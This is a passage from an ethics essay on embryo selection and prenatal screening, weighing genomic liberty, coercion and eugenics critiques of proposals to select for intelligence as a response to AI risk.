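Medical staff can unintentionally narrow a choice by making one option the normal next step. Denmark's prenatal screening for Down syndrome is a well-documented example. Before 2004, Danish doctors offered testing mainly to women aged 35 or over. Under new national guidelines, they then offered every pregnant woman a free risk assessment early in pregnancy. The stated aim was to support informed choice, not to prevent births. More than 90% of women came to accept the assessment, and over 95% of those who receive a diagnosis end the pregnancy. Within two years, the number of babies born with Down syndrome fell from about 60 a year to about 30.

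Nobody forced these women, and many surely made the choice they wanted. But the way a health service offers a test seems to affect how many people take it. The Netherlands introduced a similar program in 2007, and for several years fewer than a third of pregnant women took part. Dutch midwives first asked a woman whether she wanted to hear about screening, and most women under 36 had to pay for it. The fee and different attitudes to disability probably explain some of the gap, so the comparison cannot show how much was due to offering the test routinely.

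Genetic counseling can add to the pressure. Rodríguez López reports widespread concern that counselors sometimes steer parents when they are supposed only to inform them, and that some parents have later regretted following such advice.

An IQ score predicts far less than a Down syndrome diagnosis does, so parents have less reason to act on it. But acting on it is much easier, because IVF patients with several embryos must pick one anyway, while a pregnant woman has to decide whether to end a pregnancy. If clinics printed IQ scores on every report, Awad's results suggest that many couples would use them, including some who would have declined the test.

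### When pressure is coercion

Rodríguez López argues that none of these private pressures makes parents unfree. She says a public health service that refused to treat avoidable genetic diseases would coerce poor couples, because they could not afford to decline the test. But a private school that admits only vaccinated children does not coerce parents as long as public schools remain open. It changes their options, but parents who dislike vaccines can still choose among those that remain.

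She applies the same reasoning to Ashkenazi Jewish communities where testing for carriers of Tay-Sachs disease, a fatal childhood illness, has become almost a coming-of-age ritual. Young people there may have to choose between leaving things to nature and fitting in, but the choice is still theirs. Some people will wish the test had never existed. In her view, the test leaves them worse off but no less free, and nearly every new technology leaves somebody worse off.

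This is right about disapproving neighbors, but it depends on parents still having decent alternatives. If the good public schools closed, a private school's entry rule would begin to work like a law. It seems reasonable to say that pressure becomes coercion when someone threatens to take away something a person needs or has a right to, in order to make her comply. By this standard, an employer who dismissed workers for refusing embryo screening would be coercing them, while a mother-in-law who only showed her disapproval would not.

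Positional races fall outside this definition of coercion because nobody in them threatens anyone. In the example, the family that refuses ends up $13,000 worse off, though its rival only wanted to help its own child. A policy that guards only against coercion will not address this serious loss.

### Protecting people who refuse

Benson-Tilsen proposes that clinics keep parents' genetic choices private, perhaps by law. Neighbors who do not know whether a couple screened their embryos cannot easily blame them for the result. Privacy works less well if couples who did screen like to talk about it, since people may then take silence as a sign of refusal. It also does not stop a race between parents, because the benefits depend on the children's abilities, whether or not others know how they got them. Secrecy may even lead parents to overestimate how many of their rivals are selecting embryos.

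Neutral counseling would help most against the pressure of medical routine. A clinic could adopt the Dutch practice of first asking couples whether they want to hear about a test, and leave IQ off the report unless they request it. Furrer's results suggest that even the order in which a counselor mentions benefits and harms can matter, so perfect neutrality is probably impossible. But counselors can easily avoid the most obvious steering, such as presenting refusal as the choice that needs explaining.

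Refusal should also carry no penalty from any institution that people depend on. Genomic liberty already prevents the state from punishing it. In the United States, the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 also bars health insurers and most employers from demanding genetic tests, and its protection includes information about embryos. The act does not cover life insurance or private schools, so a legislature that wanted to protect people who refuse would have to cover those too.

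None of these measures stops a positional race, and critics of genomic liberty consider this its greatest weakness. One critic told Benson-Tilsen that if the state may not limit parents' choices, the only defense is to appeal to their consciences, and that such appeals have seldom stopped races. Benson-Tilsen agreed that the problem is significant and acknowledged a tension between leaving decisions to individuals and recognizing that some decisions cannot be left to them. Races for some traits may slow on their own. If most men were tall, for example, height would impress people less, though parents would still have a reason to keep their son from being the shortest boy in his class.

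Agar would let the state try to restrict choices made merely for positional advantage, an answer that genomic liberty rules out. Sparrow could reply that officials would then be judging traits again. They would, but their judgment would be narrower than he fears. They would have to ask whether anyone would be better off if everyone had the trait, which is largely a question of fact. They could answer it without deciding whether an athlete's life is better than a monk's.

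A government that accepts genomic liberty can still ease the pressure on parents by reducing the rewards they compete for. If the place in the example were worth $40,000 instead of $100,000, selecting would add only about $5,200 to a family's expected gain, less than the $6,000 it costs, so neither family would select unless the child also benefited in other ways. Governments can reduce the rewards by paying for more places at good universities or by narrowing the pay gap between the best jobs and the next best. Such reforms are slow and expensive, and they would not ease the pressure to select for height, where the reward is mostly other people's admiration.

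## Whether a collective purpose undermines a voluntary policy

Liberal eugenics leaves genetic choices to parents because the choices concern their own children. The AI-risk argument supports the same freedom, but on the grounds that everyone would be safer if more children grew up to be extraordinarily intelligent. Someone who accepts this argument may not want to force anyone, but still has a stake in what parents choose, because the plan fails if most of them want something other than intelligence.

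A collective purpose is not sinister in itself. Cavaliere argues that decisions about having children affect the size and makeup of the whole population, so considering only the parents' interests is not enough. People also defend ordinary fertility treatment on public grounds. Biopolitical Times' *Eugenics, from Victorian to Postmodern* describes an essay in which the head of a British clinic group argued that IVF is a good investment for the state. He cited an estimate that each child conceived through IVF pays over £100,000 in net lifetime taxes, while each birth costs the public about £13,000 to £16,000.

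Few couples would mind if the government paid for their IVF partly because their children would later pay taxes. But that interest in tax revenue also gives the government a reason to prefer embryos likely to become high earners. Supporting enhancement to reduce AI risk raises the same worry, with human survival at stake instead of tax revenue.

### The Eugenical Maxim

Benson-Tilsen wants more people of exceptional intelligence because of AI, but he rejects eugenics. His essay *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics* looks for an idea that all eugenicists shared, which is difficult because eugenics took many forms.

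He argues that force was not the shared idea, because most eugenicists did not set out to use it. They wanted to prevent disease or save public money, and in time those aims seemed important enough to justify force. He also rejects state action as the shared idea, because a mass movement that pressured poor or dark-skinned people not to have children would be wrong even if no official took part.

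Benson-Tilsen thinks eugenicists were united by a line of reasoning he calls the Eugenical Maxim. According to the maxim, some traits are Good for a child to be born with and others are Bad, and children's traits taken together are extremely important because there will be so many children. Therefore, "we" should do our utmost to "use available tools to give future children Good traits and not Bad traits".

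Eugenicists disagreed about which traits were good, who would benefit from them, who "we" were, which tools to use, and which other moral rules the goal could override. Benson-Tilsen finds the central mistake in the word "we", because people who accept the conclusion assume that their own group's judgments about traits are correct and should apply to everyone.

He illustrates the mistake with an imaginary ideology called "euphemics". It reasons that some statements are good and others bad, and that people make so many of them that their quality matters enormously, so society should make people say good things. This would require a Ministry of Truth. Someone can agree that some statements are better than others and still reject that conclusion, because they think no authority is competent or trustworthy enough to choose for everybody.

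The AI-risk argument resembles the maxim in everything but its conclusion. It treats high intelligence as a good trait and multiplies its value by the number of people it might save. Benson-Tilsen warns that such reasoning is dangerous, because a benefit to all of society can seem to outweigh any one person's freedom. Preventing human extinction is about as large as a benefit can be, so people with this motive need an especially firm reason not to impose their judgment on parents.

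### Genomic emancipation

Benson-Tilsen's alternative is genomic emancipation, which means developing technology that lets parents make genetic choices for their own future children. Genomic liberty is the part of this ideology that limits the state. Although he thinks some traits are better than others, he writes that this "is not what justifies the use of reprogenetics". A future child cannot choose its own genes, and leaving them to chance can also harm it. He thinks parents should decide because they are closest to the child and care most about how its life goes.

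He says that when people ask who decides what "good" means, a eugenicist answers "Someone" and a supporter of genomic emancipation answers "No one". By "No one" he means that no person or institution should decide for everybody.

Supporters may hope that parents' choices will make humanity more intelligent, but on this view they may pursue that hope only by making the technology available, not by pushing parents in "the right direction". Benson-Tilsen writes that if changing genes required serious interference with people's reproduction, "then we would have to find another way".

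Under a voluntary policy, the state could give all parents vouchers for reprogenetics clinics, but not vouchers for having non-autistic children. Clinics should let parents choose trait by trait. If they sold only a ready-made "health index", its designers would in effect be choosing for the parents. Clinics should also describe the technology accurately, whereas a eugenicist would present it favorably to increase its use. Many separate companies should provide it, because the owner of a dominant company could influence a whole population's genes without any law.

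The last rule may be the hardest to follow. Mother Jones (2026) reports that backers of genetic optimization companies include Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and Marc Andreessen, who are also heavily invested in AI. When the magazine asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking over a well-meaning entrepreneur's technology, he conceded that he had no great answer. Investors can decide which genetic scores a company develops and which it advertises, even though they cannot choose a couple's embryo.

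The theory also leaves room for compulsion. Benson-Tilsen says that a benefit to society does not justify making anyone have particular genes, "almost regardless" of how large the benefit is, and human survival is the benefit most likely to tempt someone to make an exception. Genomic liberty is firmer because it rules out compulsion.

His definition of eugenics also favors his own side. Some critics define eugenics as imposing anyone's idea of good traits on anyone else, which would include two parents choosing for their child. He prefers a narrower definition because it separates bad policies from good ones more cleanly. His definition is therefore useful for writing rules, but it cannot prove that parental choice is harmless, because he chose it with that conclusion in mind.

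### What the critics' evidence supports

Stephen Hsu, a co-founder of Genomic Prediction, has described the AI motive as eugenics more bluntly than most of its opponents. He told The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that some of the rationalists, a Berkeley community in which many people fear AI, were "committed to a long-term eugenics program" to create smarter humans, who would then make AI safe. Law in Action's *Silicon Valley Has Best Genes for Embryos* reprints the passage.

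The remark carries some weight because Hsu knows the field and helped create the market. It shows he thinks some supporters have a goal beyond individual families. But in this passage he named nobody and described no policy. A "program" could be a law, a charity or a plan among friends. The same article, in an opening reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society, quotes Benson-Tilsen calling the technology "one of our best hopes". This confirms Benson-Tilsen's motive but doesn't show that he would override parents' choices.

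The philosopher Émile Torres makes a broader accusation in Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* (2025). Despite its title, the article is about a more distant future, not embryo selection. Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of hiding their hope that "posthumans", probably digital ones, will eventually replace our species, and calls this "digital eugenics".

Much of the evidence is Yudkowsky's own words. He said he would ultimately sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to create superintelligences that cared about each other and had fun, but added that people do not face this choice. In another conversation, he raised "basic moral questions about whether it's ethical for humans to have human children" if they could have transhuman children instead.

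Yudkowsky compared having an unenhanced child, when an enhanced one was possible, to deliberately having a disabled child, so he might think that parents who refused enhancement were doing something wrong. But people think many choices are wrong without wanting laws against them, and the article does not discuss embryo selection, subsidies or laws about children's genes. It is a good reason to ask what Yudkowsky wants in the long run, but it contains no evidence that he would force or pay parents to choose intelligence.

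Torres also agrees that an uncontrolled superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but thinks nobody could ever control one and calls for a permanent ban. If control is impossible, more intelligent researchers could not solve alignment, though they might still help enforce the ban.

Part of the accusation relies on association. Torres places Yudkowsky and Soares in "TESCREAL", a group of futurist ideologies that Torres and the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru named. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, asks whether the label is informative. It is of little use here, because legislators can know that a writer is a transhumanist without knowing which law the writer wants.

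The Center for Genetics and Society, a California group critical of genetic selection and embryo editing, says many scholars and advocates fear a new eugenics "guided by market dynamics and individual choice, rather than government policies". Biopolitical Times, which the Center publishes, acknowledges that today's companies focus on families while Galton focused on race, and that most sellers and buyers would reject "race betterment". Even so, it sees a "through line" from the early eugenicists' interest in "better babies" to today. Today's companies do resemble the early eugenicists in this respect, but the resemblance does not show that both lead to the same laws.

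The Center's newsletter, *Spotlight on surrogacy regulation* (2026), makes two more specific charges against plans for "superbabies" who could outsmart AI. It says such plans would reinforce existing inequalities and "dangerous eugenic ideas". Researchers could test the first charge by studying who uses the technology and what happens to their children.

Benson-Tilsen partly agrees with the second charge. He expects that the old eugenic arguments would gain support if people came to think it important to influence their children's genes. Authoritarian governments would also have more reason to impose a technique once it worked well. This is a better objection than any remark by Hsu or Yudkowsky, because it applies even if every current supporter is sincere about parental choice.

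### Parents who choose for the good of others

Sometimes the parents themselves have the collective purpose. Savulescu has defended procreative beneficence, the principle that parents have strong moral reason to choose the child who can be expected to have the best life. In *Procreative Altruism*, Douglas and Devolder (2013) propose a second principle to go with it, that if a couple have decided to have a child and can select, they have "significant moral reason" to choose a child who will contribute more to other people's wellbeing than any alternative.

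They illustrate this with a couple who have two embryos. One would become Paul, whose genes incline him to break promises when he can get away with it. The other would become Liza, who lacks this tendency. Both would have good lives, and Paul's would be slightly better, but Liza would do much more for other people. Procreative beneficence favors Paul. Douglas and Devolder think most people will feel that the couple have a significant, though perhaps not decisive, reason to choose Liza.

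Douglas and Devolder don't say how much weight parents should give to strangers' interests. Parents might consider these interests only when choosing between embryos whose lives would be equally good. Critics may object that procreative altruism uses the child as a tool. Douglas and Devolder reply that parents must still give weight to the child's own wellbeing, and that most people already accept having a second child partly as a companion for the first.

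The strength of parents' AI-related reason to select for intelligence depends on the technique. If one in a hundred people above 4 SDs became an alignment researcher, as in the earlier example, a couple would have about a 1 in 430,000 chance of having a child who became such a researcher with the weak technique, and about a 1 in 600 chance with the strong one. For couples today, even a slight health advantage in another embryo seems a better reason to choose it. Parents could reasonably take the AI motive more seriously if the strong technique existed.

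Douglas and Devolder write about moral reasons, not legal duties, but they concede that governments could have an incentive to force parents to comply because everyone would benefit. Sparrow makes a similar point against Harris and Savulescu in *A not so new eugenics*: if parents have a duty to enhance their children because the consequences are good, one would expect the state to encourage or even require enhancement, yet both philosophers deny this.

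Defenders of a voluntary policy could answer that state programs usually have worse consequences than free choice. The history of eugenics supports that answer, but someone who expects extinction might think that this time the danger outweighs the usual harms. Genomic emancipation protects parents' freedom better because it does not make that freedom depend on a calculation of the benefits to society.

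An altruistic couple can weigh any sacrifice against what they know about their own family. A ministry or donor cannot do this for them, and may want sacrifices the couple would not choose. Procreative altruism is therefore compatible with a fully voluntary policy as long as nobody makes altruism a condition of parents' access to the technique.

### The test of unwanted choices

A motive for removing a ban is different from a standard for deciding who gets what. Many people defend free speech because open debate helps society find the truth, but speakers do not have to say anything useful. Similarly, a legislator might vote to legalize a technique because of AI, and parents could use it without knowing or caring why. The motive becomes a standard if it determines who can use the technique, which choices earn money, or what happens to people who choose differently.

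Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that a believer in parental freedom and a eugenicist who hopes to introduce force later might recommend some of the same actions today. It may therefore be hard at first to tell which view a supporter holds. The two would disagree openly only when parents made choices that did not serve the collective purpose.

That suggests a test. Suppose a strong technique is safe and cheap, and parents understand what it can do, but many decline it and most who use it choose health or an even temperament over intelligence. Would the people who supported the technique because of AI accept this, or would they ask for incentives?

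They could accept it and still try to persuade parents or improve the technology. The table gives examples of responses that would pass or fail.

| What parents do | Response that passes | Response that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Choose health over intelligence | Improve the technique so that they can have both | Pay a bonus for the highest IQ score |
| Choose an even temperament | Publish what is known about its effects | Offer free treatment only to those who also select for intelligence |
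| Ask not to see IQ scores | Leave the scores off the report | Rank embryos by IQ on every report |
| Decline altogether | Ask why, and deal with concerns about safety or cost | Take away a benefit |

Passing could set back the AI-risk plan. If parents gave equal weight to health and intelligence, as in the earlier example, a supporter who accepted their choice would give up about four fifths of the expected children above 4 SDs. Better technology could reduce the conflict, and Benson-Tilsen expects strong reprogenetics to remove trade-offs between biologically separate traits. But it would not help with parents who do not want a child of extraordinary intelligence.

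Judging by his writing, Benson-Tilsen passes the test, because he rejects both rewards for particular traits and any duty to use the technology. Nobody can know whether he or his donors would keep to this if AGI seemed close and few parents were interested. Yudkowsky and Soares have not given a clear answer, since they leave open whether the state should subsidize augmentation. The test would matter less if the small team of altruistic people they have in mind were made up of adults who could consent for themselves.

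Anomaly, Gyngell and Savulescu (2019), in *Great minds think different*, come close to addressing the test directly. They expect most parents to prefer extraverted children, who tend to be happier and earn more, but argue that society also needs introverts, citing Apple, which the introverted Steve Wozniak founded with the extraverted Steve Jobs. They admit that free choice may produce a worse mix of people than is possible. Still, they would generally defer to informed parents and use a few simple rules to prevent serious harm, partly because governments make predictable mistakes too.

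Anomaly and colleagues' argument also gives people worried about AI a practical reason to accept parental choices they dislike. The argument cites research suggesting that a varied group often solves complex problems better than an equally large group of very bright people who think alike. If alignment is a problem of this kind, a program that pushed all parents toward the same profile might weaken the alignment research it was meant to help.

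Anomaly passes the test on which embryo parents choose but fails it on who becomes a parent. He told Mother Jones that some of Herasight's clients do not care about IQ at all, and he seemed content to leave that to them. Yet in his 2018 defense of eugenics, he worried that successful women who had no children would have "bad effects on the gene pool", and he saw reasons in principle to pay some other people not to reproduce.

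Malcolm Collins, a prominent campaigner for higher birth rates, has a similar worry about who has children. He told the magazine that humans must become much more intelligent or perish. On his podcast he complained that "the dumb ones" would make up a growing share of the population and make it harder for geniuses to do their jobs. He is ranking living people by how much he wants more people like them, whether or not he would support a law about it. Collins was an early investor in Bootstrap Bio, a now-closed company that aimed to modify intelligence. Its founders made the narrower argument that too few people now have the ability to control a dangerous AGI.

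How much pressure parents might face depends on the policy's goal. If the goal is to raise or protect the population's average ability, every couple that refuses makes it harder to reach. Supporters who only want a few thousand more people of extraordinary ability can leave most families alone, because no particular couple's refusal matters much. This narrower goal threatens parents' freedom mainly if almost nobody volunteers.

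A version of the test also applies to critics. Suppose well-informed parents, under no pressure, chose to enhance their children's intelligence. Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society argues that if people saw genetically modified children as biologically better, existing inequalities would become much worse. A ban on these grounds would also override parents' choices for a collective purpose. It would not involve ranking families or telling them which traits to prefer, and preventing inequality might be a good enough reason for it. But someone who supports such a ban cannot reject the AI-risk argument merely because its purpose is collective.
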